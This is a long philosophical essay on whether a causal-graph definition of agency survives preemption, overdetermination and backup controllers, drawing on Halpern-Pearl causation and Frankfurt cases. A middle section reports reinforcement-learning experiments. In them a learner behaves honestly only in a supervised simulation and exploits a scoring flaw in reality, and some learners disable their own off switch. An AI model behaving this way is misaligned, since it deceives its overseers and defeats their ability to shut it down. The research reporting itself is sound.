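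The theory still has trouble with its own central examples. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if Billy had thrown early enough to beat Suzy, the bottle would have broken earlier, so his throw has some influence on the breaking. Lewis must treat this change to Billy's throw as too large to count, but he has no general measure of how large is too large. The theory also still counts too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences the fire's timing, but Bennett thinks it caused the delay, not the fire. *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* (Jovanovic, 2025) challenges the theory with a different kind of example, in which a controller stands ready to intervene if someone makes the wrong choice.

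The verdict about trumping is open to dispute. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, finds little reason to regard it as a kind of preemption. If he is right, it isn't obviously a mistake for a theory to treat the two officers alike.

### Holding the backup fixed

Halpern and Pearl approach the rock case with structural equations, the same tool used above for the mouse. Five variables take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws (*ST*), Billy throws (*BT*), Suzy's rock hits the bottle (*SH*), Billy's rock hits it (*BH*) and the bottle shatters (*BS*). The equations are

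$$ST = 1, \qquad BT = 1$$

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH$$

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it.

| Situation | *SH* | *BH* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, with *BH* fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
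| Billy doesn't throw, with *SH* fixed at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have hit and the bottle would still have shattered, so the but-for test fails to identify her throw as a cause. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so the shattering does depend on her throw. Removing Billy's throw while holding Suzy's hit fixed makes no difference to the bottle.

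With *BH* held at 0, Billy throws accurately and nothing is in the way, but his rock strangely doesn't hit the bottle. Holding *BH* at 0 isolates the process that runs from Suzy's throw to the bottle, much as Lewis did by imagining a day without Billy. Nobody claims that Billy's rock would have failed to hit if Suzy had stayed at home.

The full 2005 definition also lets the modeller set variables to values they did *not* have. An event *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome *φ* under three conditions:

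1. Both *X* = *x* and *φ* actually happened.
2. There are some other variables *W*, with a setting *w*, and an alternative value *x′*, such that *φ* fails when *X* is *x′* and *W* is *w*. But when *X* keeps its actual value, *φ* must still happen if the modeller sets any of the *W* variables to their values in *w*, even if she also returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
3. Nothing in *X* is superfluous, so that if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" doesn't count as the cause.

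The "but" clause in condition 2 excludes Billy's throw as a cause. Without it, one could set *ST* to 0, find that the bottle now breaks only if Billy throws, and conclude that his throw was a cause. But if we keep *ST* at 0, have Billy throw, and reset *BH* to its actual value of 0, nothing hits the bottle and it doesn't break, so his throw fails the condition.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified this. The modeller may still hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. Condition 2 then reduces to

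$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w^{*}]\ \neg\varphi$$

where $w^{*}$ stands for the actual values of *W*. The formula means that if *X* were *x′* while *W* stayed as it was, *φ* would not happen. For Suzy's throw, this is the third row of the table.

The two versions differ on symmetric overdetermination. Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match would be enough to burn it down. The 2005 definition lets us suppose that the second arsonist never dropped a match. The fire then depends on the first match, so the first match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. The 2015 definition only lets us hold the second match as it actually was, lit, so the forest burns with or without the first. Neither match is a cause by itself. The forest survives if we change both matches, so the pair is the cause and each match is *part of a cause*. Halpern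 says that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes.

The distinction is useful when comparing this forest with one in which it takes both matches to start a fire. The 2005 definition counts each match as a cause in both forests. The 2015 definition counts each match as a cause by itself if both are needed, but only as part of a cause if either is enough.

The versions can also differ on trumping. Suppose each officer can order "Advance!", order "Retreat!" or stay silent, and the soldiers follow the sergeant only if the major is silent. Both officers order "Advance!". If the model contains only the two orders and the soldiers' response, the 2005 definition lets the modeller set the major to silent. The response then depends on the sergeant's order, so that order counts as a cause. The 2015 definition requires the major's order to stay as it was while the modeller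 tests the sergeant's, so changing the sergeant's order makes no difference. The major's order does count as a cause, because changing it to "Retreat!" makes the soldiers retreat. But if the model leaves out "Retreat!", the soldiers advance if either officer gives the order. The equation is then the same as for the two arsonists, and the 2015 definition makes each order part of a cause.

Whether Suzy's throw counts as the cause also depends on which variables the model includes. If we leave out the two variables for hits, only *BS* = *ST* ∨ *BT* remains, and Suzy and Billy have identical roles. According to Halpern and Pearl, a model can identify the actual cause in a case of preemption only if it contains some variable whose value depends on which candidate was responsible. They compare this with a murder trial, where the side on which the bullet entered the body may show who fired it. They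 consider this dependence on the model a good thing, because it focuses debate on which model represents the situation better.

Halpern and Pearl also describe the bottle moment by moment, because a variable called "Suzy's rock hits" may seem to build the answer into the model. In this version, the bottle is hit at a given moment if somebody has thrown a rock that arrives then and the bottle is still whole, and it is broken if it has just been hit or was already broken. These rules don't specify whose rock hits, yet Suzy's throw still comes out as the cause. So the extra detail needed here is information about timing, which doesn't have to include which throw was the cause.

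### The same equations with different verdicts

A harder problem arises when two situations have equations of exactly the same form but seem to call for different verdicts. One of them is the case in which Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit together, with

$$BS = ST \vee BT, \qquad ST = BT = 1$$

In the other case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Eric Hiddleston, a bodyguard believes that a killer has poisoned a man's coffee, and adds an antidote. In fact the killer had decided not to poison it. The man survives, but surely not because of the antidote, since there was no poison for it to counteract.

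Let *A* be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, *N* be 1 if there is no poison, and *V* be 1 if the man survives. He survives if either condition holds:

$$V = A \vee N, \qquad A = N = 1$$

The two cases differ only in the names of their variables, so a definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the antidote the same way as Suzy's rock. The 2005 definition counts both as causes, and the 2015 definition counts both as parts of causes. Either answer is reasonable for the rock but wrong for the antidote.

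Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, argues that structural equations omit the difference between a system's *default* state and a departure from it. Normally, nobody throws rocks at bottles, and coffee contains no poison. Peter Menzies built this difference into the test by holding the other variables at their most normal values. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock is held at not thrown, and the man's survival doesn't depend on the antidote, because the coffee is held at harmless.

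This gives the expected answers, but it requires a standard of normality. "Normal" can mean frequent, or it can mean legally or morally acceptable. In a town where children throw rocks at bottles every afternoon, throwing is frequent but not acceptable, so what caused the shattering could depend on which sense we chose. Hall also offered a new theory of causation, and Hitchcock (2009) replied with his own counterexamples in *Structural Equations and Causation*.

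The other response is that the models contain too few variables. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) examines a range of supposed counterexamples and finds that each description fits two different stories, and that people's intuitions differ between the two. Adding variables to the models distinguishes the stories, and the definition then gives the intuitive answer for each.

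The antidote shows how this can work. Suppose we add a variable *P* for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, so that

$$P = A \wedge \neg N, \qquad V = N \vee P$$

*P* was actually 0, since there was no poison to neutralise. If we hold *P* at 0 and put poison in the coffee, the man dies whether or not the bodyguard adds the antidote. The absence of poison by itself is therefore a cause of his survival, and the antidote is not part of one. Like Billy's throw, the antidote doesn't count because the process by which it would have worked never took place.

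This reply is convincing for the antidote, because neutralising a poison is a real chemical event that the smaller model left out. It would be less convincing if modellers kept adding variables until they got the answer they wanted, since they would then be choosing the model to fit their intuition. *Essential Structure for Causal Models* (2025) therefore proposes a principle for deciding when a model is fit to use, independent of the method used to identify causes in it. The adaptation definition would face a corresponding problem if an agent and a non-agent had the same mechanised graph and no reasonable added variable could reveal the difference between them.

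## Do overdetermination and cancellation defeat the agency definition too?

When two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, neither match counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the forest would have burned with only one. An experiment on an agent can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the mouse lives in a box with two feeders at the right end. When it goes right, each feeder that is on drops a pellet. One pellet is a full meal, worth 1, and a second adds nothing. When it goes left, it always finds half a meal, worth 0.5. Both feeders are on, and the mouse goes right.

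The experimenter switches off the first feeder, gives the mouse time to learn about it, and sees no change. She switches it back on and tries the second, with the same result.

| First feeder | Second feeder | Value of right | Value of left | Mouse goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 0.5 | right |
| off | on | 1 | 0.5 | right |
| on | off | 1 | 0.5 | right |
| off | off | 0 | 0.5 | left |

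If the experimenter stopped there, she would conclude that the feeders have no influence on the mouse's policy. But leave-one-out discovery also tests the first feeder with the second kept off, and then the first feeder determines which way the mouse goes. She therefore draws an arrow from the first feeder to the policy and, by the same reasoning, one from the second.

Neither arrow is terminal, because the mouse cares about the feeders only as a source of food. If its meal stopped depending on whether pellets dropped, it would ignore the feeders. The arrow that identifies the mouse's choice as a decision comes from the mechanism for the food. The experimenter can find that arrow with both feeders on by filling them with sawdust, which will make the mouse go left. Redundancy therefore hides the influence of each feeder, but the experimenter would miss the agent only if she tested nothing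 except the feeders.

### Which contexts each test allows

The difference between the tests is easier to see in symbols. Let the mouse's policy be $\pi = g(m_1, \dots, m_n)$, where the $m$'s are the settings of the other mechanisms, and let a star mark the actual settings. Mechanism $i$ passes the but-for test if, for some alternative setting $m_i'$,

$$g(m_i',\, m^*_{-i}) \neq g(m_i^*,\, m^*_{-i})$$

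where $m_{-i}$ stands for every mechanism except $i$. Leave-one-out discovery draws an arrow from mechanism $i$ if there are *any* settings $m_{-i}$, $m_i$ and $m_i'$ for which

$$g(m_i',\, m_{-i}) \neq g(m_i,\, m_{-i})$$

The second condition contains no stars, so neither situation it compares has to be the actual one. Computer scientists have separate words for the two conditions. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, call an on/off variable *sensitive* at a setting if flipping it there changes the output, and *relevant* if it is sensitive at some setting. With both feeders on, neither is sensitive, but both are relevant.

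The definitions of actual causation from the previous section fall between these two. We can apply them to the feeders by treating "the mouse's policy is to go right" as the effect.

| Test | Where the other variables may be held | Verdict on one feeder when both are on |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Wherever they would be if only the candidate changed | Not a cause |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | As above, or frozen at their actual values | Part of a cause, together with the other feeder |
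| Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition | Other values too, if the effect passes a further check | A cause |
| Leave-one-out discovery | Any values | Influences the policy |

The agency algorithm therefore already includes a more liberal version of the repair that theories of causation needed. This version follows from what an arrow means in a causal graph, which is why Kenton and colleagues can prove in one line that leave-one-out discovery finds the right arrows. They didn't add the repair to deal with redundancy.

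Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent's policy to differ between two settings of the surrounding mechanisms, which may differ in every mechanism at once. Leave-one-out discovery would find every such policy responsive, although this condition looks looser still. Suppose we start from one setting and change the mechanisms one at a time until we reach the other. The policy is different at the end, so it must have changed at some step, and only one mechanism changed at that step. Leave-one-out discovery includes that comparison, so it draws an arrow.

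So an experimenter who tries every context can detect a responsive policy despite redundancy, as long as she can produce the settings this requires. If nobody could switch off or empty the feeders, she could not produce the setting in the last row of the first table.

*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination relative to a theory, as occurring whenever the theory recognises a cause that fails the but-for test. If we apply this definition to agency, each feeder is an overdetermining influence on the policy, because the algorithm finds it and the but-for test doesn't. The feeders are therefore not an objection to the algorithm, since an objection would need an influence that the algorithm misses too.

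### Two changes that cancel

Changing several things at once can also conceal adaptation. In the original example, the mouse on the ice keeps its footing with probability *p* = 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. Suppose a second laboratory repeats the experiment with a floor that usually sends the mouse the wrong way (*p* = 0.25) and cheese that is usually on the left (*q* = 0.1). Going right still gets the cheese with probability 0.70, so the mouse goes right in both laboratories. A clockwork toy that always went right would produce the same results. If only the floor or only the cheese's usual side had changed, going right would have succeeded with probability 0.30, so the mouse would have gone left, while the toy would still have gone right.

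This is the reverse of the feeder case, where only a joint change revealed the adaptation, and it is much easier to deal with. As long as neither probability is one half, moving either *p* or *q* to the other side of one half reverses the best choice. An experimenter who varies one thing at a time will therefore notice the adaptation almost immediately. Someone who compares behaviour in two environments that differ in many ways may miss it, and most observations of animals and firms outside a laboratory are comparisons of this kind.

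In causal discovery, researchers who infer arrows from observed correlations usually have to assume *faithfulness*, which rules out influences that exactly cancel. Kenton and colleagues' graphs are faithful by construction, because an arrow means only that one variable's equation depends on another variable.

### Why theories of causation can't be this permissive

Allowing any context solves the problem easily, but philosophers didn't do the same for causation because it would wrongly make Billy's throw a cause of the shattering.

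Even some restricted versions count too many things as causes. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) discusses an example from Hopkins and Pearl. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man doesn't shoot. A third man loads and fires his own gun, and the prisoner dies. Halpern and Pearl's first definition, from 2001, allowed the modeller to suppose that the second man had fired and the third had not. The death then depends on whether the first man loaded the gun, so loading it counts as a cause of death, even though nobody fired it. The 2005 definition blocks this by requiring that the prisoner still die if the modeller makes only some of the supposed changes. If the modeller supposes only that the third man didn't fire, the second man still doesn't shoot and the prisoner lives.

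In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) found that this was still not enough and proposed considering only contingencies more normal than what actually happened. A definition of agency should not copy that restriction. Both feeders in the mouse's box are normally on, so the experimenter would not be allowed to keep one off while she tested the other, and the overdetermination problem would return.

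The permissive rule gives wrong answers about what caused a particular event, but it works for agency because the question there is what can influence what. Loading the second gun didn't kill the prisoner, but loading a gun can affect whether a prisoner dies. Similarly, Billy's throw didn't break this bottle, but whether he throws can affect whether a bottle breaks.

Still, a permissive rule can make very faint responsiveness look robust. A nervous mouse might always bolt to the right unless the light, temperature and smell of the box are all exactly to its liking, in which case it looks for the cheese. If all three are wrong, the experimenter has to change all three before the location of the cheese makes any difference. She then draws the same arrow as for an ordinary mouse. It seems right to say that the nervous mouse can adapt, but the arrow doesn't show how rarely it does.

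One could keep the arrow and attach a number to it, borrowing a measure from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. If someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each supporter seems less responsible for the result than if it had been 6 to 5. Their *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the candidate cause makes a difference by itself. In the 6–5 election *k* is 0, and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. In the 11–0 election five other people would have to switch sides first, so it is 1/6. By the same formula, each of the two feeders would score 1/2, and the cheese would score 1/4 for the nervous mouse and 1 for an ordinary one.

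### What it costs to try every context

Suppose there are *k* feeders instead of two, and one pellet is still enough for a full meal. Only one of the $2^k$ combinations of on and off makes the mouse go left. With ten feeders, an experimenter could switch off any nine and see no change in the mouse's behavior. If she set each feeder by tossing a coin, she would need 1,024 attempts on average to find the combination that reveals the adaptation. After each attempt, she would have to wait for the mouse to learn.

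If she suspected the feeders were backups for one another, she could switch them all off at once or use the sawdust. The search takes a lot of work only when she doesn't know which features of the world are backups for each other.

In the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, Kenton guessed, without having looked into it closely, that the time needed for causal discovery grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of *pairs* to test does grow at that rate, but the number of contexts grows exponentially.

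A cleverer design can save a great deal. Bshouty and Costa study how many tests it takes to identify an unknown on/off rule that involves *n* variables but depends on at most *d* of them. Any deterministic method that is sure to succeed needs a number of tests on the order of

$$2^d \log n$$

and they construct a set of tests that comes within a factor of about *d* of this. The reason for the lower limit is much like the problem with the feeders. Suppose that, for some group of *d* variables, there is one combination of settings that the experimenter never tries. A rule that responds only to that combination will then give the same results as a rule that never responds at all.

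Irrelevant variables add little testing, since *n* appears only inside a logarithm. With twenty mechanisms, and ignoring constant factors, $2^d \log_2 n$ is about 35 if the policy depends on at most three of them and about 4,400 if it may depend on ten. The exhaustive procedure uses 262,144 contexts for every pair. The amount of testing therefore depends mainly on how many things the policy depends on jointly. A real mouse is harder to test than these rules, because mechanisms such as slipperiness have more than two settings, the experimenter doesn't know *d* in advance, and she can't read off the policy without error.

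Errors are a particular problem for a rule that accepts a difference in any single context. An experimenter estimates a policy from a limited number of rounds, so two estimates will sometimes differ by chance. If each comparison had a 1% risk of a false alarm, 262,144 comparisons would produce about 2,600 false alarms, and she would draw an arrow to the policy of a clockwork toy. To keep the overall risk at 1%, she would have to cut the risk in each comparison to about one in 26 million. False alarms can also make her miss an agent, because an arrow loses its terminal label if the policy responds in even one context where the choice has no effect.

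Questions about actual causation are also computationally hard, even for a modeller who already knows all the equations. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved that deciding whether something is a cause under the 2005 definition is harder in the worst case than NP-complete problems, unless several classes of problem believed to be distinct are the same. Halpern's 2015 definition is computationally easier to apply because it allows fewer contexts. But an agency test can't restrict the contexts in that way, because it would then fail to find an arrow from either feeder.

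### What an agent can respond to, and what moved it this time

Now suppose only the first feeder is on. The mouse goes right only because of the first feeder, but the mechanised graph still contains an arrow from each feeder, because the graph is the same whichever feeders are on. It shows what the mouse's policy *can* respond to, but doesn't identify which of these things explains the mouse's current policy.

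Kenton and colleagues move between two ideas in their introduction. Describing a system's output as "moved by reasons" refers to the exercise of a capacity on some occasion, whereas saying that the system would act differently if it knew that the world worked differently refers to the capacity itself. Their algorithms test the capacity.

There is a good case that this difference makes the analogy with causation fail. Agency is a standing feature of a system, as fragility is of a glass, and a mouse is still an agent while it is asleep. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a 2025 paper that adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency", accordingly lists abilities a system must have, such as representing how actions are related to outcomes. Preemption cases are puzzles about which of two candidates produced a particular result, and they don't arise when the question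 is only whether a system has a capacity.

Work on causation supports this separation. *From Type to Token* (2026) distinguishes claims about kinds of events, which people check against regularities in a population, from claims about a single event, which they can check, if at all, only by considering how that event would have gone in other conditions. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), every existing framework defines general causation precisely, but a universal definition of particular causation has been hard to find, and some researchers have given up looking for one. If the adaptation definition needs only general causation, it does not depend on the unsettled definition of particular causation.

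A system that can adapt may still owe its present policy to luck. This is a problem because the contrast between the firm and the rock was supposed to explain why they behave as they do. Suppose a mouse habitually turns right in every unfamiliar place. In its new box the food happens to be on the right, so it never has a reason to change. It would learn to go left if the food moved, so the test correctly classifies it as an agent, but its habit alone would have produced the same policy. Whether it now goes right because of the food is as hard to settle as any question about Suzy and Billy.

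*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant, Alice, who has bad credit. The lender rejects her because she is a woman, and never runs the credit check that would also have led to a rejection. The lender's rule can respond to credit, but credit played no part in this decision. Anyone holding the lender to account would need to know what led to Alice's rejection, and a list of everything the rule can respond to would not tell them.

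Both arguments seem right, but they address different questions. Overdetermination and cancellation don't defeat the adaptation definition as an account of which systems are agents, but they do show that it needs additions to explain what it is to act for a particular reason. No published work seems to test the definition against preemption or overdetermination. The closest remark in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary is a complaint that the meaning of adapting "counterfactually" is unclear, and the choice of contexts is part of the answer.

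One possible addition is to find the graph first and then apply a definition of actual causation to its mechanisms. Halpern's 2015 definition makes the pair of feeders the cause of the mouse's policy when both are on, and only the first feeder the cause when the second is off. In the second laboratory, the floor and the location of the cheese each count as a cause of the mouse going right, because changing either alone would have sent it left. These answers are sensible, but the approach brings in unresolved disputes about defaults and the choice of variables. Halpern also limits his definition to models without loops, so it would not apply directly to two firms whose pricing rules respond to each other.

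## Does a backup controller hide an agent or make one appear?

The mouse's two feeders were backups for each other in its environment. A backup can also be between the mouse's choice and its movements, or inside the system that makes the choice. Whether an experimenter finds an agent depends on where the backup is and what she measures.

### A guard who overrides every move

A guard stands beside the mouse's three squares. Whichever way the mouse sets off, he picks it up and puts it down in the right-hand square. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*, so going left and going right have the same expected payoff, *q*. If the experimenter lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse eats far less often, but neither direction becomes better than the other. A mouse that doesn't switch between equally good options will therefore keep its old policy. If the experimenter ran only this test, she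 would conclude that the mouse wasn't an agent.

The full procedure avoids this mistake. The guard affects how the mouse's position *X* depends on its choice *D*, so he is part of the mechanism $\tilde X$. The experimenter can choose mechanisms freely, so she can replace this one with *X* = *D*, which amounts to removing the guard and drying the floor. The mouse then gets cheese with probability *q* if it goes right and 1 − *q* if it goes left, so it switches sides when the experimenter moves the cheese.

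One might object that this verdict applies to a different situation, since the guarded mouse can't influence anything and the guard may never leave. Philosophers who study *dispositions*, such as fragility, have a standard answer to this kind of objection. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, a fragile glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break, yet it seems no less fragile. Mark Johnston (1992) called the packing a masker, and Alexander Bird (1998) called it an antidote. A *mask* stops a disposition from showing without removing it. The guard masks the mouse's ability to adapt, because he blocks the effects of its choice without changing the mouse.

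Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject this description of the glass. They argue that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without the packing*. The adaptation definition doesn't depend on who is right. It requires only that some change to the world would shift the policy, and both sides can agree that the mouse would adapt if the guard left.

A guard could also do more than mask the mouse's ability to adapt. After months of being carried to the same square, the mouse might stop learning from what happens to it. If it still didn't adapt after the guard left, we should conclude that he had destroyed the ability.

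### Learners that ignore the guard

Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to a guard of this kind, using a model from Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). In the model, a program learns from rewards by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and a supervisor or a fault may change the program's actions.

The usual model of reinforcement learning is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability of reaching each next state. Langlois and Everitt add a rule for overrides,

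$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the program ends up carrying out action *a* in state *s* when its policy is $\pi$. Without overrides this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. They call $\pi$ the *virtual* policy, and they call the pattern of actions that actually take place the *empirical* policy. For the guarded mouse, the virtual policy might be "go left" while the empirical policy is "go right".

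In the version Kenton and colleagues analyse, a separate variable represents the action after any override, and each decision affects the next state only through that variable. Their procedure draws an arrow from the override mechanism to the policy, because a policy that ignored the overrides would generally get less reward. The procedure correctly identifies two decisions and assigns both to one agent.

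That arrow depends on the assumption that agents choose the best response, and some common learning algorithms don't. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-term value of each action in each state. After each step it updates the estimate for the action $A_t$ that it actually carried out:

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \tfrac{1}{N}\left(R_t + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)\right)$$

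Here *N* counts how often that action has occurred in that state, $R_t$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. An override changes which estimate the program updates, but not the value that the estimate approaches. Langlois and Everitt prove that, if every action keeps occurring in every state, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without overrides.

They tested this with a program that could do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the program chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If it exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the program earned −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs.

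| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Reward from that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | behaves honestly | exploits | 3 |

Q-learning acts as if the supervisor weren't there. Empirical Sarsa allows for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it avoids reality, where the supervisor would catch it. The evolution strategy compares whole policies by their total reward and finds the one that deceives the supervisor. In another test, where a program could disable its own off switch, Q-learning left the switch alone and the other two disabled it.

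Q-learning also causes a problem for the agency test, which follows from Langlois and Everitt's theorem, although they don't discuss it. If a Q-learner takes the mouse's place and the guard tosses a coin to decide which way to carry it, the Q-learner's choice has no effect. But the Q-learner updates its estimates for the direction in which it was carried, so it learns that moving right succeeds with probability *q* and moving left with probability 1 − *q*. When the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, the Q-learner's policy changes to "go left".

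The arrow from the cheese is therefore no longer labelled terminal, and the procedure fails to identify a decision. The mouse that followed the smell of cheese failed the test in the same way, by breaking the assumption of fixed tie-breaking. Q-learning is a less unusual example than that mouse because it is a textbook algorithm.

The result depends on which action the learner records. If it recorded the direction it *chose*, both directions would succeed half the time, and it would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved. Langlois and Everitt similarly note about their own experiments that Q-learning does take overrides into account if the designer records actions before the override and treats the override as part of the world.

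### A guard inside the measured choice

Suppose the experimenter records the direction of the mouse's first step as *D*, but a harness turns every first step to the right before she records it. *D* is then always "right", whatever she does to the floor or the cheese. The policy she measures never varies, so no arrow points to it and she finds no agent.

Being free to choose the mechanisms doesn't help this time. To test whether the policy responds to other mechanisms, she can reset all of them, but she can't reset the policy's own mechanism, because then she would be choosing the policy herself. The harness is now part of that mechanism, so she can't reset it. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, she is measuring the empirical policy and has no variable for the virtual one.

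This verdict seems wrong because the mouse is the same hungry animal as before. The only difference is that the interference comes slightly earlier.

A defender can reply that the experimenter needs another variable. If she records the tension in the mouse's muscles before the harness acts, she can treat the harness as part of the link between that tension and the first step. She can then reset the link so that the step follows the muscles, as she did with the guard. Kenton and colleagues accept that the coarseness of the variables may affect whether the procedure discovers an agent.

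The defender could also accept the verdict and say that it applies to the combined system of mouse and harness, which doesn't adapt. That answer is reasonable if the goal is only to predict where the mouse will go, but it doesn't settle whether the mouse itself is an agent.

The case is less clear if the guard is part of the mouse's own body, such as a reflex that turns every attempt to go left into a step to the right. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing's own make-up can mask its dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi imagines a triangle whose internal structure would turn it into a rectangle as soon as anyone began to count its corners. It is still a triangle until then, but he thinks a glass whose internal structure would similarly protect it whenever something struck it is not fragile. Several other philosophers reject this contrast.

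If Choi is right and agency works like fragility, a mouse with a permanent reflex of this kind isn't an agent, and the test gives the correct answer. But agency doesn't seem to work like fragility here. A person who can't move or speak after a stroke may still have goals and plans, and may change those plans when she hears some news. The damage is inside her body, yet it seems to hide her agency rather than remove it. An experimenter would need some other variable, such as eye movements or brain activity, to detect her agency.

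### An adaptive controller on standby

The third position for a backup raises the opposite worry. Imagine a toy mouse with two controllers. The first always sends it right. The second knows the current settings of the floor and the cheese, and takes over only when the first is about to go the worse way. (Some trained neural networks also contain components that take over when others fail.)

With the usual settings, *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, the first controller moves the toy, which gets the cheese with probability 0.70. If the experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, the second controller takes over and sends the toy left. Its chance of getting the cheese stays at 0.70 instead of falling to 0.30. The toy's policy is therefore

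$$\text{go right if } (2p-1)(2q-1) \geq 0, \text{ and otherwise go left}$$

which is exactly the policy of a real mouse that goes right whenever the two directions are equally good. No mechanism intervention on the floor or the cheese could tell the toy and the mouse apart. The test classifies both as agents.

This may seem wrong on an ordinary day, when the cheese is on the right and the second controller does nothing. The controller that moved the toy would have sent it right wherever the cheese was, so it succeeded by luck, just as the rock fits the pipe by luck.

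The case resembles the one in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, with the first controller in Suzy's position. If its rule had been "go left", the second controller would have taken over and sent the toy right anyway, so the first controller's rule fails the but-for test. If we hold the second controller idle, as it actually was, the toy's direction depends on the first controller's rule, so Halpern's 2015 definition counts that rule as a cause.

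The cheese's location, however, passes the ordinary but-for test. If the cheese had usually been on the left, the toy would have gone left. The backup hides the toy's dependence on its first controller and creates a dependence on the cheese. The toy therefore goes right *because* the cheese is there, in the sense that the second controller would otherwise have stopped it.

A defender of the verdict can also point to human habits. A woman drives to work by the same route every morning with her mind on other things, but would turn off if she saw that the road was closed. Nobody would say that she stops being an agent on mornings when the road is open. It would be hard to explain why her idle attention counts toward her being an agent if the toy's idle controller doesn't count in the same way.

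### The watcher and the coasting driver

Philosophers have studied backup controllers for decades because of a question about moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, until about fifty years ago most people on both sides of the debate about determinism assumed that a person is responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise.

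Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) is the best-known attack on this principle. He begins with a man, Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him severely to make him do the same thing. If Jones acts only on his original reasons, the threat doesn't make him any less responsible, even though it would have been enough to make him act.

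One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two decisions. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will manipulate Jones's brain so that he decides and acts as Black wants. Jones makes the decision Black wants on his own, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that he is fully responsible, because everything happened just as it would have without Black.

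Black is in the reverse position to the toy's second controller. To compare them, suppose Black watches a real mouse and will make it decide to go right if it is about to decide to go left. The experimenter records only the final decision.

| System | What acts on an ordinary day | What stands by | If the cheese moves to the left | Test of the whole system | Test of the part that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
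| Toy with two controllers | a fixed rule | an adaptive controller | the toy goes left | agent | not an agent |
| Mouse watched by Black | an adaptive mouse | Black, who always wants "right" | the mouse still goes right | no agent found | agent |

One reply to Frankfurt, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom" response, is that Black needs some earlier sign of what Jones is about to do. Jones could have avoided giving that sign, so he had a small alternative after all. Whether that alternative matters for responsibility is debatable, but the sign is useful to an experimenter. A backup controller that intervenes only when necessary must detect what the mouse is about to do, and the experimenter can record what it detects. The mouse's twitch will depend on where the cheese is, even if its final decision doesn't. The harness gives her no such sign,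 because it steers every step without detecting anything.

Frankfurt's later essay *The Problem of Action* (1978) contains an example much closer to the toy, which Di Nucci quotes in full in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*. A car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt says the car's movement is still under the driver's guidance, because he was ready and able to intervene. More generally, he calls behaviour purposive if something would correct it when its success was in danger, even if no correction ever takes place.

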